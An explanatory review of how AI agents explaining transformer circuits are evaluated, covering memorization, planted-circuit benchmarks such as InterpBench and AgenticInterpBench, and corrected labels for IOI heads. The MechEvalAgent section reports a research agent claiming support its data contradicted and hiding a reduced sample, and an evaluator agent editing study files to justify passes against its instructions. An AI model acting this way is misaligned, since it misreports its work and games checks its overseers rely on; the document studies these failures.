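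The false-name check described earlier for human annotators would be a more direct test. When the agent requested experiments on head 9.9, it would receive real results from an induction head, such as 5.5, measured at the position where the induction head acts. Unlike shuffled results, these would be coherent, so the agent would have no reason to distrust them. If it still described a name mover, it would be using its memory.

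### Guessing without remembering

A model can also answer a question well without ever having seen the published answer. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude several times about the entity-tracking circuit, which works out what is in a box from a list such as "the radio is in Box Z". Each time, Claude said it did not recognise the circuit and could not name any heads. It still gave a broadly correct outline of how such a circuit would have to work.

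Claude suggested that early heads link each object to its box and middle heads store these links. In its account, when the prompt mentions Box Z again, other heads find the earlier mention, and late heads copy "radio" to the end. The last step is essentially the published role of the "value fetcher" heads, which make up 40 of the circuit's 64 entries, so this one correct guess covers most of the circuit.

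Claude's other guesses were less accurate. It thought the middle heads might copy the object's identity to the box's name. In the published account, several groups of heads compute and pass on the object's position, which the value fetchers use to find the object. Claude also placed the final step in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer model like GPT-2 small, but the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29 of LLaMA-7B.

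Informed guessing like this needs a different remedy from memorization. Researchers can avoid memorization by using a circuit published after the model's training data ends, but a model that understands the task and knows what attention heads usually do can still guess the roles in the new circuit. Haklay and colleagues point out that the small number of well-studied behaviours makes guessing easier.

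Recall and guessing also lead to different answers. An agent that recalls the published analysis can supply arbitrary details that nobody could guess from the task, such as the fact that head 0.10 belongs with the duplicate token heads even though it failed to show that behaviour on random tokens. An agent that guesses gets the obvious parts of the mechanism right and the unexpected ones wrong. In the IOI circuit, a name mover is obvious because some component has to produce the name, but a negative name mover is unexpected.

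Researchers could measure how much guessing contributes by adding a third system that gets no experimental results. It would have to explain each component using only the same prompts, component numbers, token positions and list of components. If it scored 60% and the agent scored 70%, the experiments would account for at most ten percentage points of the agent's score. The one-shot system can't serve this purpose because it is given many experimental results.

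An agent sometimes doesn't need experiments, even when it is unlikely to have memorized the answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reports a trial in which Claude Code, a general coding agent, had to explain 31 small circuits that researchers had built themselves. In four cases, the agent worked out the task from examples of inputs and outputs and never loaded the model.

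### Checking the research instead of the answer

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which evaluates research agents by checking whether a study's conclusions follow from its own code and data. It runs the code, tries to reproduce the results and tests whether the findings carry over to new examples or another model. For each study, it fills in a checklist of pass-or-fail questions, such as whether the conclusions match the recorded results.

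They applied it to 30 interpretability studies. In ten of these, a research agent tried to replicate earlier work, including the IOI, greater-than, acronym and docstring circuits. In another ten, it investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories from papers by human researchers.

The research agent failed to replicate the IOI circuit, although it reported that its evidence "strongly supports" the published hypothesis. Its circuit's average logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, compared with 87% for the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. The negative value means that the agent's circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one, on average.

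Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion. That's plausible, but the instructions for replication tasks included the hypothesis, so an agent that tends to report success would have written the same thing without remembering it. The researchers say that research agents often report positive results despite weak evidence.

A judge that compared only conclusions would have given this study full marks, because its conclusions agreed with the literature even though its own data contradicted them.

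In the acronym replication, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked, but it had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. MechEvalAgent reran the analysis and got 0.72, so the true result was better than the reported one. The human expert who reviewed the study did not notice the discrepancy.

Bai and colleagues had human experts fill in the same checklists. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 86.4% of the checks for the replication studies and 80.5% for the other two kinds of study. Some agreement would happen by chance, because most checks pass. MechEvalAgent passed 75% of the checks on the replication studies, and if the experts had passed the same share at random, the two would have agreed 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The actual 86.4% is clearly higher, but it isn't as close to perfect as it sounds.

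Human experts identified 87 failures across the 30 studies. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had not. Most of those 51 concerned reproducing or generalising the results, which takes people a lot of time. The experts rated MechEvalAgent's judgments above 4.7 out of 5 on average. However, there were only three experts, who all co-wrote the paper, and only one reviewed each study. It would be useful to know how often two experts agree.

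Running the code seems to help the evaluator agree with the experts. When Bai and colleagues gave it only the written report, or let it read the code without running it, agreement fell to about 45% on average because it failed studies too often.

The full system tended to make the opposite mistake. In early runs, it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers later restricted its access to the files, but they report that it still tends to avoid negative feedback and to use any ambiguity in the checklist to award a pass. So they ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed every time.

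MechEvalAgent has its own protection against recall. It repeats a study in a fresh session, using the plan and the code without access to the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then checks for results that rely on outside sources or memorized information. This check is sensible, but it relies on one language model to detect recall by another, and even people who were looking for recall in the IOI analyses found it hard to detect.

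### How later agent studies limit recall

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) uses planted mechanisms and leaves out the two IOI tasks in the collection it draws on. It also includes one circuit from ordinary training, for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. This circuit was published after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models tested, so they are unlikely to be recalling it if those dates are accurate.

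*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a task with far more possible answers. An agent receives a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and must find which of 131,072 SAE features in the model Gemma-2-9B-IT best represents it. The agent writes short texts, sees which features are active on them, compares the candidates and submits the number of one feature. The paper tests ten agents on 20 such concepts.

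A model's general knowledge is little help in choosing one number out of 131,072, so informed guessing is much less of a concern than with six published descriptions. Tan and colleagues also kept agents from looking up the answer by disabling network access and withholding the test texts and the expert features used for comparison. An agent could still remember the answer in principle, because the expert features come from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and some of its pages could be in the model's training data.

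The scores give some evidence of whether agents simply recited the expert's choices. Each feature an agent chooses gets separate scores for how strongly it responds to the concept compared with other features, how well it distinguishes the concept from similar text, and how much it pushes the model towards the concept when researchers add it to the model's activations. Choosing the same feature as the expert earns no points in itself. On the first measure, the expert's feature scores 100 by definition, and the best agent averaged 75. On the third, the expert features averaged 58 and the best agent 31. An agent that had recited the expert's choices would have scored much higher on both.

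Scoring a feature's behaviour also lets an agent disagree with the expert and still do well, or even do better. The comparison with published circuits instead takes a point away from an agent that finds a better explanation than the original researchers did.

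## Tests on models built to contain a known mechanism

Researchers can reduce the risks of memorized answers and mistaken references by building a known mechanism into a model and testing whether a method or an agent can recover it.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. Some change each position separately, as an MLP layer does, while others select positions and average a value over them, as an attention head does.

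One of their examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Conmy and colleagues later used the same program as a planted circuit. It has three lines:

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

prevs = all positions up to and including this one

frac_prevs = the average of is_x over prevs

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation.
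2. It works out which values each operation could produce.
3. It translates each operation into an MLP layer or an attention head.
4. It assigns these to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. It writes everything out as ordinary weight matrices.

In the compiled model, an MLP layer computes is_x and writes it into the residual stream. An attention head in the next layer attends equally to every token so far and averages their is_x values.

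| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x (MLP layer) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs (attention head) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The model's residual stream has only 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. They are there only because attention and MLP layers have to alternate.

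Compiled models don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and their variables never overlap, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions. An interpretation method might do well on a compiled model only because its parts are neatly separated.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more natural by training a compression of the residual stream. The running-fraction model still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model also got almost every answer right, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. It seemed to represent each token's target position as a single number, while the compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the compressed model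 worked.

### Retraining the model while keeping its circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) to train a new transformer to copy the compiled model's internal steps as well as its answers. The new model has up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no part in the circuit. Each component of the compiled circuit has an assigned counterpart in the new model. In the running-fraction model, for example, the MLP in layer 0 has to compute is_x and head 1.2 has to compute the fraction.

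Training penalises the new model for three kinds of error:

- **Wrong effect inside the circuit.** Suppose the compiled model reads "x a c x", but researchers replace its is_x values with those from "a x x a". Its answer becomes 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. When they make the same replacement in the new model's first MLP layer, the new model should give that answer too.
- **Any effect outside the circuit.** If researchers replace the output of an unused head with its output on "a x x a", the answer should stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. This penalty is what makes the method "strict".
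- **Wrong answers.** The new model should also do the task correctly when nobody interferes with it.

Gupta and colleagues found that without the second penalty, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output. With it, replacing any one of these components changed at most 9% of the answers in the 16 models they studied most closely. The weights also became more realistic. In the running-fraction model, the KL divergence between the distribution of weights and that of a normally trained model was 6.87 for the compiled version and 0.16 for the retrained one.

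InterpBench contains 86 of these models. Because researchers know the intended circuits, they can measure the errors of circuit-finding algorithms more exactly. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that missed edges accounted for 72% to 81% of the errors three algorithms made on these models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses some of the InterpBench models to show that the more faithful of two circuits can do worse on new inputs.

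### An earlier benchmark of black-box functions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on more than 2,000 functions with known definitions, before anyone had tested them on planted circuits. One function gives the capital of any country outside South America and returns "undefined" for South American countries. Others imitate a neuron that responds to one topic. An agent could choose inputs and see the outputs, but could not look inside the function.

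The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. According to MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, agents usually understood a function's general behaviour but often missed details, especially where the function was noisy or irregular. They did better when the researchers gave them relevant inputs to start from.

FIND can't test whether an agent understands a mechanism, because it treats functions with the same outputs as identical. Later agents could do more than query a black box. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes one, MAIA, which uses tools to explain neurons and to create and edit example inputs. Three people who worked on FIND also worked with Haklay on the 2026 study of agents and published circuits.

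### AgenticInterpBench and HyVE

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) introduces AgenticInterpBench, which contains 84 of the InterpBench models and a description of the role of each of their 163 circuit components. The researchers wrote these descriptions by tracing each component back to the line of the program it was trained to carry out. They also gave each component one of five tags.

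| Tag | What the component does | Kind of component | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, such as by counting | Attention head | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of the current token | MLP layer | 15 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

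In the running-fraction model, the MLP layer is an indicator and the attention head is an aggregator.

Khan and colleagues left out InterpBench's two IOI models because an agent might repeat what it remembers about IOI instead of relying on its experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 could recite most of the published circuit. Remembered head numbers would be useless in these models, which have only six layers, but the IOI circuit that Gupta and colleagues planted still runs from a duplicate token head through an S-inhibition head to a name mover. An agent that remembered this sequence of roles would have most of the answer.

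The agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the list of components in the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. For each component, it writes code to observe what the component does, proposes a role, and designs an intervention to test it. If the result contradicts the proposed role, it can try again, for up to three attempts in total. It receives the five tags only after it has studied every component.

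In one run on the running-fraction model, HyVE found that the MLP layer's output was nearly identical for all tokens except "x", for which it was very different. HyVE proposed that the layer detects "x", which is also the layer's published role. It then swapped the layer's outputs between "x" and another token, which had almost the same effect as swapping the tokens themselves.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the written descriptions, and each description received the lower of the two scores.

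| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without an error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because simple guessing also scores fairly well. Answering "mapper" for every component would get 72 of the 163 tags right, or 0.44. Every attention head is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP layer has one of the other three tags, so guessing by component type does much better. Answering "aggregator" for every head and "mapper" for every MLP layer would get 104 right, or 0.64. This is the fairer comparison, because HyVE has access to the component type. Claude's 0.79 is about 129 correct tags,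 25 more than this rule gets, while Qwen's 0.67 is only about five more.

The written descriptions are harder to guess. Model judges scored each one 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly correct) or 1 (correct), and the best average was 0.59. Two human raters checked a sample, and the judges agreed with them fairly well (a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Correctly describing the whole task is weaker evidence that an agent understands the circuit, because the agent can often infer the task from the examples. On a subset of 31 circuits, Claude Code, the general coding agent, described the task as accurately as HyVE running on the same model, even though Claude Code had run a causal intervention on only 15 of them.

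### Where the agents went wrong

The proposed roles usually fitted what the agents had observed. Khan and colleagues rated this fit from 0 to 2 for 17 components, and the three commercial models averaged 1.94. Qwen averaged 1.41 because it often added details it had not observed.

The tests of those roles were weaker. In a circuit that detects spam words, HyVE found that an MLP layer was strongly active and proposed that it combined information from earlier tokens. To test this, HyVE planned to remove the layer's output on spam words and predicted that performance would drop. A drop could show that the layer matters for detecting spam, but not that it uses earlier tokens.

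GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, averaging 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code almost always ran, but its test designs averaged only 1.24. The human raters agreed much less about the quality of the tests than about the descriptions, so the differences in test design are less certain. Most of the coding errors were ordinary mistakes, such as giving an array the wrong shape or misusing a library function.

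To find out how much the tests contributed, Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE without them. Claude's tag score fell from 0.79 to 0.73 and its description score from 0.58 to 0.51. GPT-5.4's description score hardly changed, perhaps because so many of its tests had failed. Keeping the tests but skipping the observations also lowered most scores. They didn't try removing both, which would have shown how well the models can guess from the examples and the list of components.

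### Whether the answer key is complete

A planted circuit is a reliable reference only if the retrained model does the task in the intended way. Gupta and colleagues looked for other mechanisms in their 16 main models by ablating the components outside each circuit. Replacing the output of one component at a time with its average changed almost nothing, but replacing it with zeros had large effects for some components. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median outside component changed 75% of the answers.

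They acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The strictness penalty also allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant to the output. Zeroing the component removes that constant, which can have a large effect even if the component computes nothing.

In their other check, they replaced all the outside components with their averages at once. This should preserve most constants, so the results are harder to explain away. Accuracy fell to 53% in the bracket model, 63% in a model that only has to repeat its input, and zero in the running-fraction model.

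Gupta and colleagues reply that changing so many components at once can push a model into states it would never normally reach. They also counted a numerical answer as wrong if it was off by more than 0.05. If they allowed errors of up to 0.25, the running-fraction model was right 84% of the time. But 0.25 is a large error for a fraction, since after four tokens it is the difference between one "x" and two.

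One possible explanation is that outside components learned to compensate for each other. In the 16 main models, the strictness penalty applied to one outside component at a time, so a second component could do the same job whenever training interfered with the first. For the 69 models they added later, Gupta and colleagues replaced random sets of outside components together to discourage what they call "backup behavior", so the answer keys for those models may be more complete.

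Retraining can also change how a component works internally. SIIT checks the output of each attention head but not how the head produces it. HyVE correctly described head 1.2 of the running-fraction model as computing the fraction of "x" tokens, but added that the head attends more to "x" than to other tokens. Khan and colleagues gave the description only half marks because the attention is equal in the program, but attention in the retrained model may differ.

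The retrained head may not follow the program in this respect. It could attend more to "x" and still produce nearly the right output, for example by adjusting how much attention it gives to the token that marks the start of the text. Khan and colleagues cite the intended attention pattern to justify the lower score, but don't report measuring the head's actual attention. HyVE may have been wrong, but confirming that would require checking the retrained model's attention weights.

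### Certainty at the cost of realism

AgenticInterpBench carries a lower risk of memorization than published circuits, because an agent is unlikely to have read the benchmark's component descriptions. Some risk remains because Gupta and colleagues had already put the programs and circuits online, and the running fraction was the main example in the Tracr paper.

Guessing is a bigger concern. The circuits average 1.94 components, and the smallest have only one. Several of the programs only add 1 to each number or take its square root, which a single MLP layer can do. When a circuit has only one component, describing that component is nearly the same as describing the task.

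Each model also does one task, and each component has one tag. In Krzyzanowski's survey of GPT-2 small, most heads seemed to do more than one thing. An agent that always looks for a single role would therefore do better on the benchmark than on a real model.

Planted circuits are also much easier to distinguish from the rest of the model. Gupta and colleagues measured how often activation patching on a single component changed the model's answer. In their planted IOI model, the median was 99% for components in the circuit, and no component outside it exceeded 0.1%. In GPT-2 small, the medians were 1.4% for the published circuit and 0.8% for the other components they tested.

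Larger planted circuits are possible but can be slow to train. *MIB* (2025) describes a 24-head model with a simplified IOI circuit, which took 70 hours to train on a powerful GPU. Training also fails for many programs. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 30 programs and kept only the eight models that passed their check. Those eight may be the ones with the simplest mechanisms.

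The people who build these models mostly accept that the models are unrealistic. Lindner and colleagues say that success on a compiled model is a minimum requirement and does not fully validate a method. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that fails on such simple models will not work on large ones.

A method can fail on planted circuits because of how researchers made the models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did poorly on InterpBench, while ACDC was among the best methods. In the CircuitKIT comparison on GPT-2 small, EAP did much better than ACDC. This was partly due to the scoring, but EAP can clearly find much of a circuit in an ordinary model. EAP relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that these were very small in their retrained models, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores.

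### The same agent on a trained model

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B learned in ordinary training and uses to add three numbers. The study that found the circuit did not describe each component's role, so Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of ten components by ablation and patching. The reference is therefore a human interpretation again and may be wrong. Three people then rated HyVE's descriptions.

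| Model running HyVE | Description quality on planted circuits | Correct in Llama | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude did very well, even on a component whose role is hard to see. Head 16.1 carries the third number to the end of the prompt, but only as a backup. Claude first proposed that the head was essential, found that ablating it had no effect, and then correctly proposed that it was a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31. With those two heads ablated, the model's accuracy was 41%, and ablating 16.1 as well reduced it to 12%.

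Gemini had the highest description score on the planted circuits and by far the worst result here. A high score on planted circuits may therefore not carry over to a trained model, though ten components are too few to say how often this would happen.

Gemini's main mistake was to assume that a component matters because its output points towards the right answer. Khan and colleagues had deliberately included two MLP layers and two attention heads that have this property but that the model hardly needs. Ablating any one of them left accuracy at 99% or higher. The planted circuits contain almost no such components, so an agent that makes the same assumption there will rarely be wrong.

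## Published circuit interpretations that were later corrected

Researchers build planted circuits partly because published interpretations can be wrong, and they have revised several of the interpretations commonly used to check new methods. A method that disagreed with one of these in 2022 may have been right, even though it looked wrong at the time. Researchers also sometimes credit a method for reproducing a label that is incorrect.

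### What the position signal in IOI consists of

In the original account of the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass on a position signal that steers the name movers away from the first "John". Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what this signal was, but they expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Some evidence came from patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moves every name but keeps the distance the same. The logit difference hardly changed (3.57, compared with 3.56), so the signal doesn't depend on a name's absolute position.

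A longer opening also leaves other things unchanged, including whether the first "John" comes before or after "and". All 15 original sentence templates join the two names with "and", so changing "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" moves the first "John" two tokens further from the second and also moves it from after "and" to before it. Exchanging the names can't show which change the model responds to.

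Kissane and colleagues used SAE features to find the answer. They looked at the second "John" in layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four induction heads. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt. They set each feature to zero in turn, and the average logit difference fell by more than 0.2 for only three. All three features respond to repeated words and depend on an earlier "and". Two matter when the word's first occurrence comes before "and", and the third matters when it comes after. The most important features in layers 3 and 6 followed the same pattern, although the researchers had not been looking for it.

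They then ran two experiments without SAEs. In both, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with the outputs from an altered sentence. They scored the result on a scale where 100% is the normal logit difference and 0% is the logit difference when those outputs are set to zero.

The first experiment changed almost everything except which side of "and" the repeated name was on. It replaced the names with random ones and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The model kept 93% of the logit difference. The original guess was therefore wrong, because this result rules out the names themselves, their absolute positions and the distance between the two occurrences as the main content of the signal.

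One other explanation survived. The signal could mean something like "this was the second name in the sentence", with no role for "and". In the second experiment, the researchers therefore changed only "and", replacing it with "alongside". The order of the names stayed the same, but the model kept only 43% of the logit difference. Five other replacements also had large effects:

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference kept |
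|---|---|
| "plus" | 68% |
| "with" | 47% |
| "alongside" | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
| "besides" | 33% |
| "including" | 29% |

Kissane and colleagues conclude that the position signal depends only on which side of "and" the name is on. Their evidence that "and" matters is stronger than their evidence that nothing else does, because a good part of the effect remains whichever word replaces "and". Some of this remaining effect may come from the separate information that the name is repeated, which these layers also carry. The model may also treat "plus" as a kind of "and". Others independently made related observations, which makes the main finding more credible.

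The same features complicate the name "S-inhibition". Kissane and colleagues measured how the route from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9 affects attention to the second name in the sentence. The signal lowers attention to that name when it is the repeated one ("Mary and John"), as the published label suggests, but raises attention to it when it is the right answer ("John and Mary"). Head 8.6 therefore partly promotes the right name on these prompts. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the attention scores over 100 prompts. The result covers one route through one head, so the other three S-inhibition heads may behave differently.

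Corrections like these don't automatically reach people who use the circuit as a reference. In their 2026 comparison, Haklay and colleagues still describe the duplicate token heads as writing the location of the repeated name, with no mention of "and". An agent that discovered the role of "and" would score no higher than one that repeated the 2022 description.

### Why head 10.7 works against the right answer

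Wang and colleagues called head 10.7 in GPT-2 small a negative name mover because it lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues showed that suppressing names is a special case of what the head does. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes better answers such as "war" more likely.

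Part of the evidence comes from ordinary web text. The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its benefit to the model. A prediction counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

1. A token from the earlier text was among the ten that the model was predicting most strongly when it reached the head.
2. The token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
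3. The token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

In the sample, 80% of the predictions met all three.

The head's weights support the same interpretation. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to when the model was predicting a given token, and it was that same token in 95.7% of cases.

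The head seems to respond to the model's prediction of a token, and not just to the token's presence. The second result could have come from the head simply matching similar vectors, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into logits. But when the researchers repeated the calculation with the token's ordinary representation in place of a prediction of it, the matches were much less consistent.

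To find out how much of the head this explains, they built a stripped-down version. It receives information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly, and it can only lower the logits of those tokens. They compared it with removing the head's direct effect on the output altogether:

effect explained = 1 − (average change with the stripped-down head / average change with no head)

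The "change" is the KL divergence from the normal model's predictions. For example, if removing the head gives an average divergence of 0.100 and the stripped-down version gives 0.023, the account explains 77% of the effect. The measured figure was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head mattered most. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label alone, because the researchers deleted everything the label doesn't cover and measured what was lost.

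Head 10.7's behaviour also isn't specific to IOI. Earlier researchers had described "anti-induction" heads, which make the next token of a repeated sequence less likely. Head 10.7 did this more than any other head in GPT-2 small on random repeated tokens, and it also had the highest copy suppression score on IOI. "Anti-induction head" and "negative name mover" are therefore two names for the same behaviour on different prompts.

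Copy suppression also partly explains why removing all three name movers hardly reduced the logit difference in the original study. When the name movers stop predicting "Mary", heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress. According to McDougall and colleagues, these two heads account for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The backup name movers use a different mechanism, which the researchers only partly understand.

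Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads help the model hedge, and this may still be right. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that the effect on confidence may be incidental. The head could instead have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers, or to offset a side effect of using one matrix for both input and output. Their account describes what the head does but does not predict exactly when or how strongly it acts.

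The copy suppression account is also much less detailed for models other than GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, the same test on the weights identified two of the three heads that most reduce the score of the right answer on IOI. In the Pythia models, copy suppression was weaker. The published IOI circuit for Pythia-160M has a negative name mover (9.1), a head that suppresses the right name (9.5) and a head that suppresses the wrong one (8.9), each in its own group. If all three work like 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the reference has split one mechanism into three according to its effect on the task, and an agent that correctly described them as the same would lose points.

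### Labels that failed a direct test

Haklay and colleagues found other doubtful labels when their agent's experiments disagreed with published descriptions. For example, Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head in their 2024 study of IOI. The agent did not consistently find that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large text dataset. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

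A head that attended at random would rarely reach 42%, so head 2.6 does tend somewhat to attend to the previous token. It may do so reliably at the token after the first "John", where the IOI circuit depends on it, and less reliably elsewhere. The low figure is enough to show that the label describes the head poorly in general. A fair test of the narrower claim would measure the head's attention at that position in IOI sentences and check whether ablating the head there disrupts the induction heads.

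The "value fetcher" heads in LLaMA-7B are a clearer case, because Haklay and colleagues tested them on the task itself. These 40 heads are supposed to find the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. Using 500 examples, Haklay and colleagues measured how often each head attended most to the right object, how often its output pointed most strongly to a wrong object from the prompt, and how often patching the head made the right answer at least 1% more likely. A value fetcher should score high on the first measure and low on the other two.

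| Head | Attends most to the right object | Output favours a wrong object | Patching helps the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 19.26 | 42% | 23% | 9% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Head 18.3 fits the label very well. Head 24.5 seems to fetch objects, but usually the wrong ones. Head 14.13 hardly ever attends most to the right object, and these results give no evidence that it fetches anything. Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the right object in more than half of the examples. Three heads did worse than the roughly 14% expected from choosing one of the seven objects in a prompt at random.

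The patching results are less damaging. Replacing any one head helped the right answer in no more than 18% of examples, so none of the heads seems to work against that answer most of the time. This doesn't show that the heads help, because patching a head with no effect would also give a low score. A head's output may also mean little until later layers have processed it, which would make the second test less reliable for early heads such as 14.13.

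The published description may still be a reasonable summary of what the 40 heads do together, but it is unreliable for grading them individually. An annotator who labels head 14.13 a value fetcher gets a point for agreeing with the reference, while one who reports that it rarely attends to the right object does not. Because the group is so large, even a modest share of wrong labels could noticeably change an agent's score.

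### Whether a label should hold beyond the task

One could defend the label "negative name mover" as a claim only about IOI, in which case head 10.7's behaviour on other text doesn't affect whether the label is right.

Deciding which prompts belong to a task is difficult. "When Mary alongside John went to the store" still requires the model to identify the indirect object, but the published mechanism works much less well on it. Wang and colleagues themselves found another example when they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the sentence that introduces the two names and the one in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the usual prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors.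 The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

A label like "previous token head" also sounds general. A reader will expect the head to attend to the previous token in a recipe or a news article, and may rely on that expectation when studying another task. McDougall and colleagues warn that hypotheses tested only on narrow sets of prompts can mislead researchers in this way.

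Requiring every label to hold on all text would be too strict. Most heads in GPT-2 small seem to do several things, and a description broad enough to cover all of them might not mention the one that matters for the task.

A sensible rule is to accept a broader label if the head's role in the task follows from it. The label "copy suppression" meets this rule for head 10.7, because the earlier layers predict "Mary" and the head must therefore lower "Mary". The narrower label "negative name mover" wouldn't let anyone predict what the head does on random tokens. Published references would be easier to use if they stated which text each label covers.

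The rule matters especially for agents. Haklay and colleagues instructed their agent to test its ideas on new prompts as well as the ones provided, but the descriptions it had to match came from researchers who had studied a narrow task. An agent that follows these instructions well is more likely to arrive at a broader label, which the judge may have trouble matching to the researchers' description.

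### Competing accounts of small networks

Researchers have disagreed even about networks small enough to study in full. A common task for such networks is group composition. A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same result as some single operation in the set. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five cards, and one rearrangement followed by another is again one of the 120. This group is called S₅. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the combined one.

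Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on seven groups, including S₅, with four random starting points for each. They concluded that all the networks use the same algorithm, which relies on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. In their account, the network turns its inputs into matrices, multiplies them and gives the highest score to the answer that matches the product. Networks trained on the same group learned different selections of its irreducible representations, which are those that can't be split into smaller representations.

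*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gave a different description of networks trained on S₅. Some of the 120 rearrangements of five cards form smaller groups. One of these groups has 20 members and divides the 120 into six blocks of 20, called cosets. The input to one neuron was almost constant within each block, so the neuron indicates which block a rearrangement belongs to. Other neurons exclude possibilities, such as a particular card ending up in a particular place. The network can find the answer by combining many facts of this kind.

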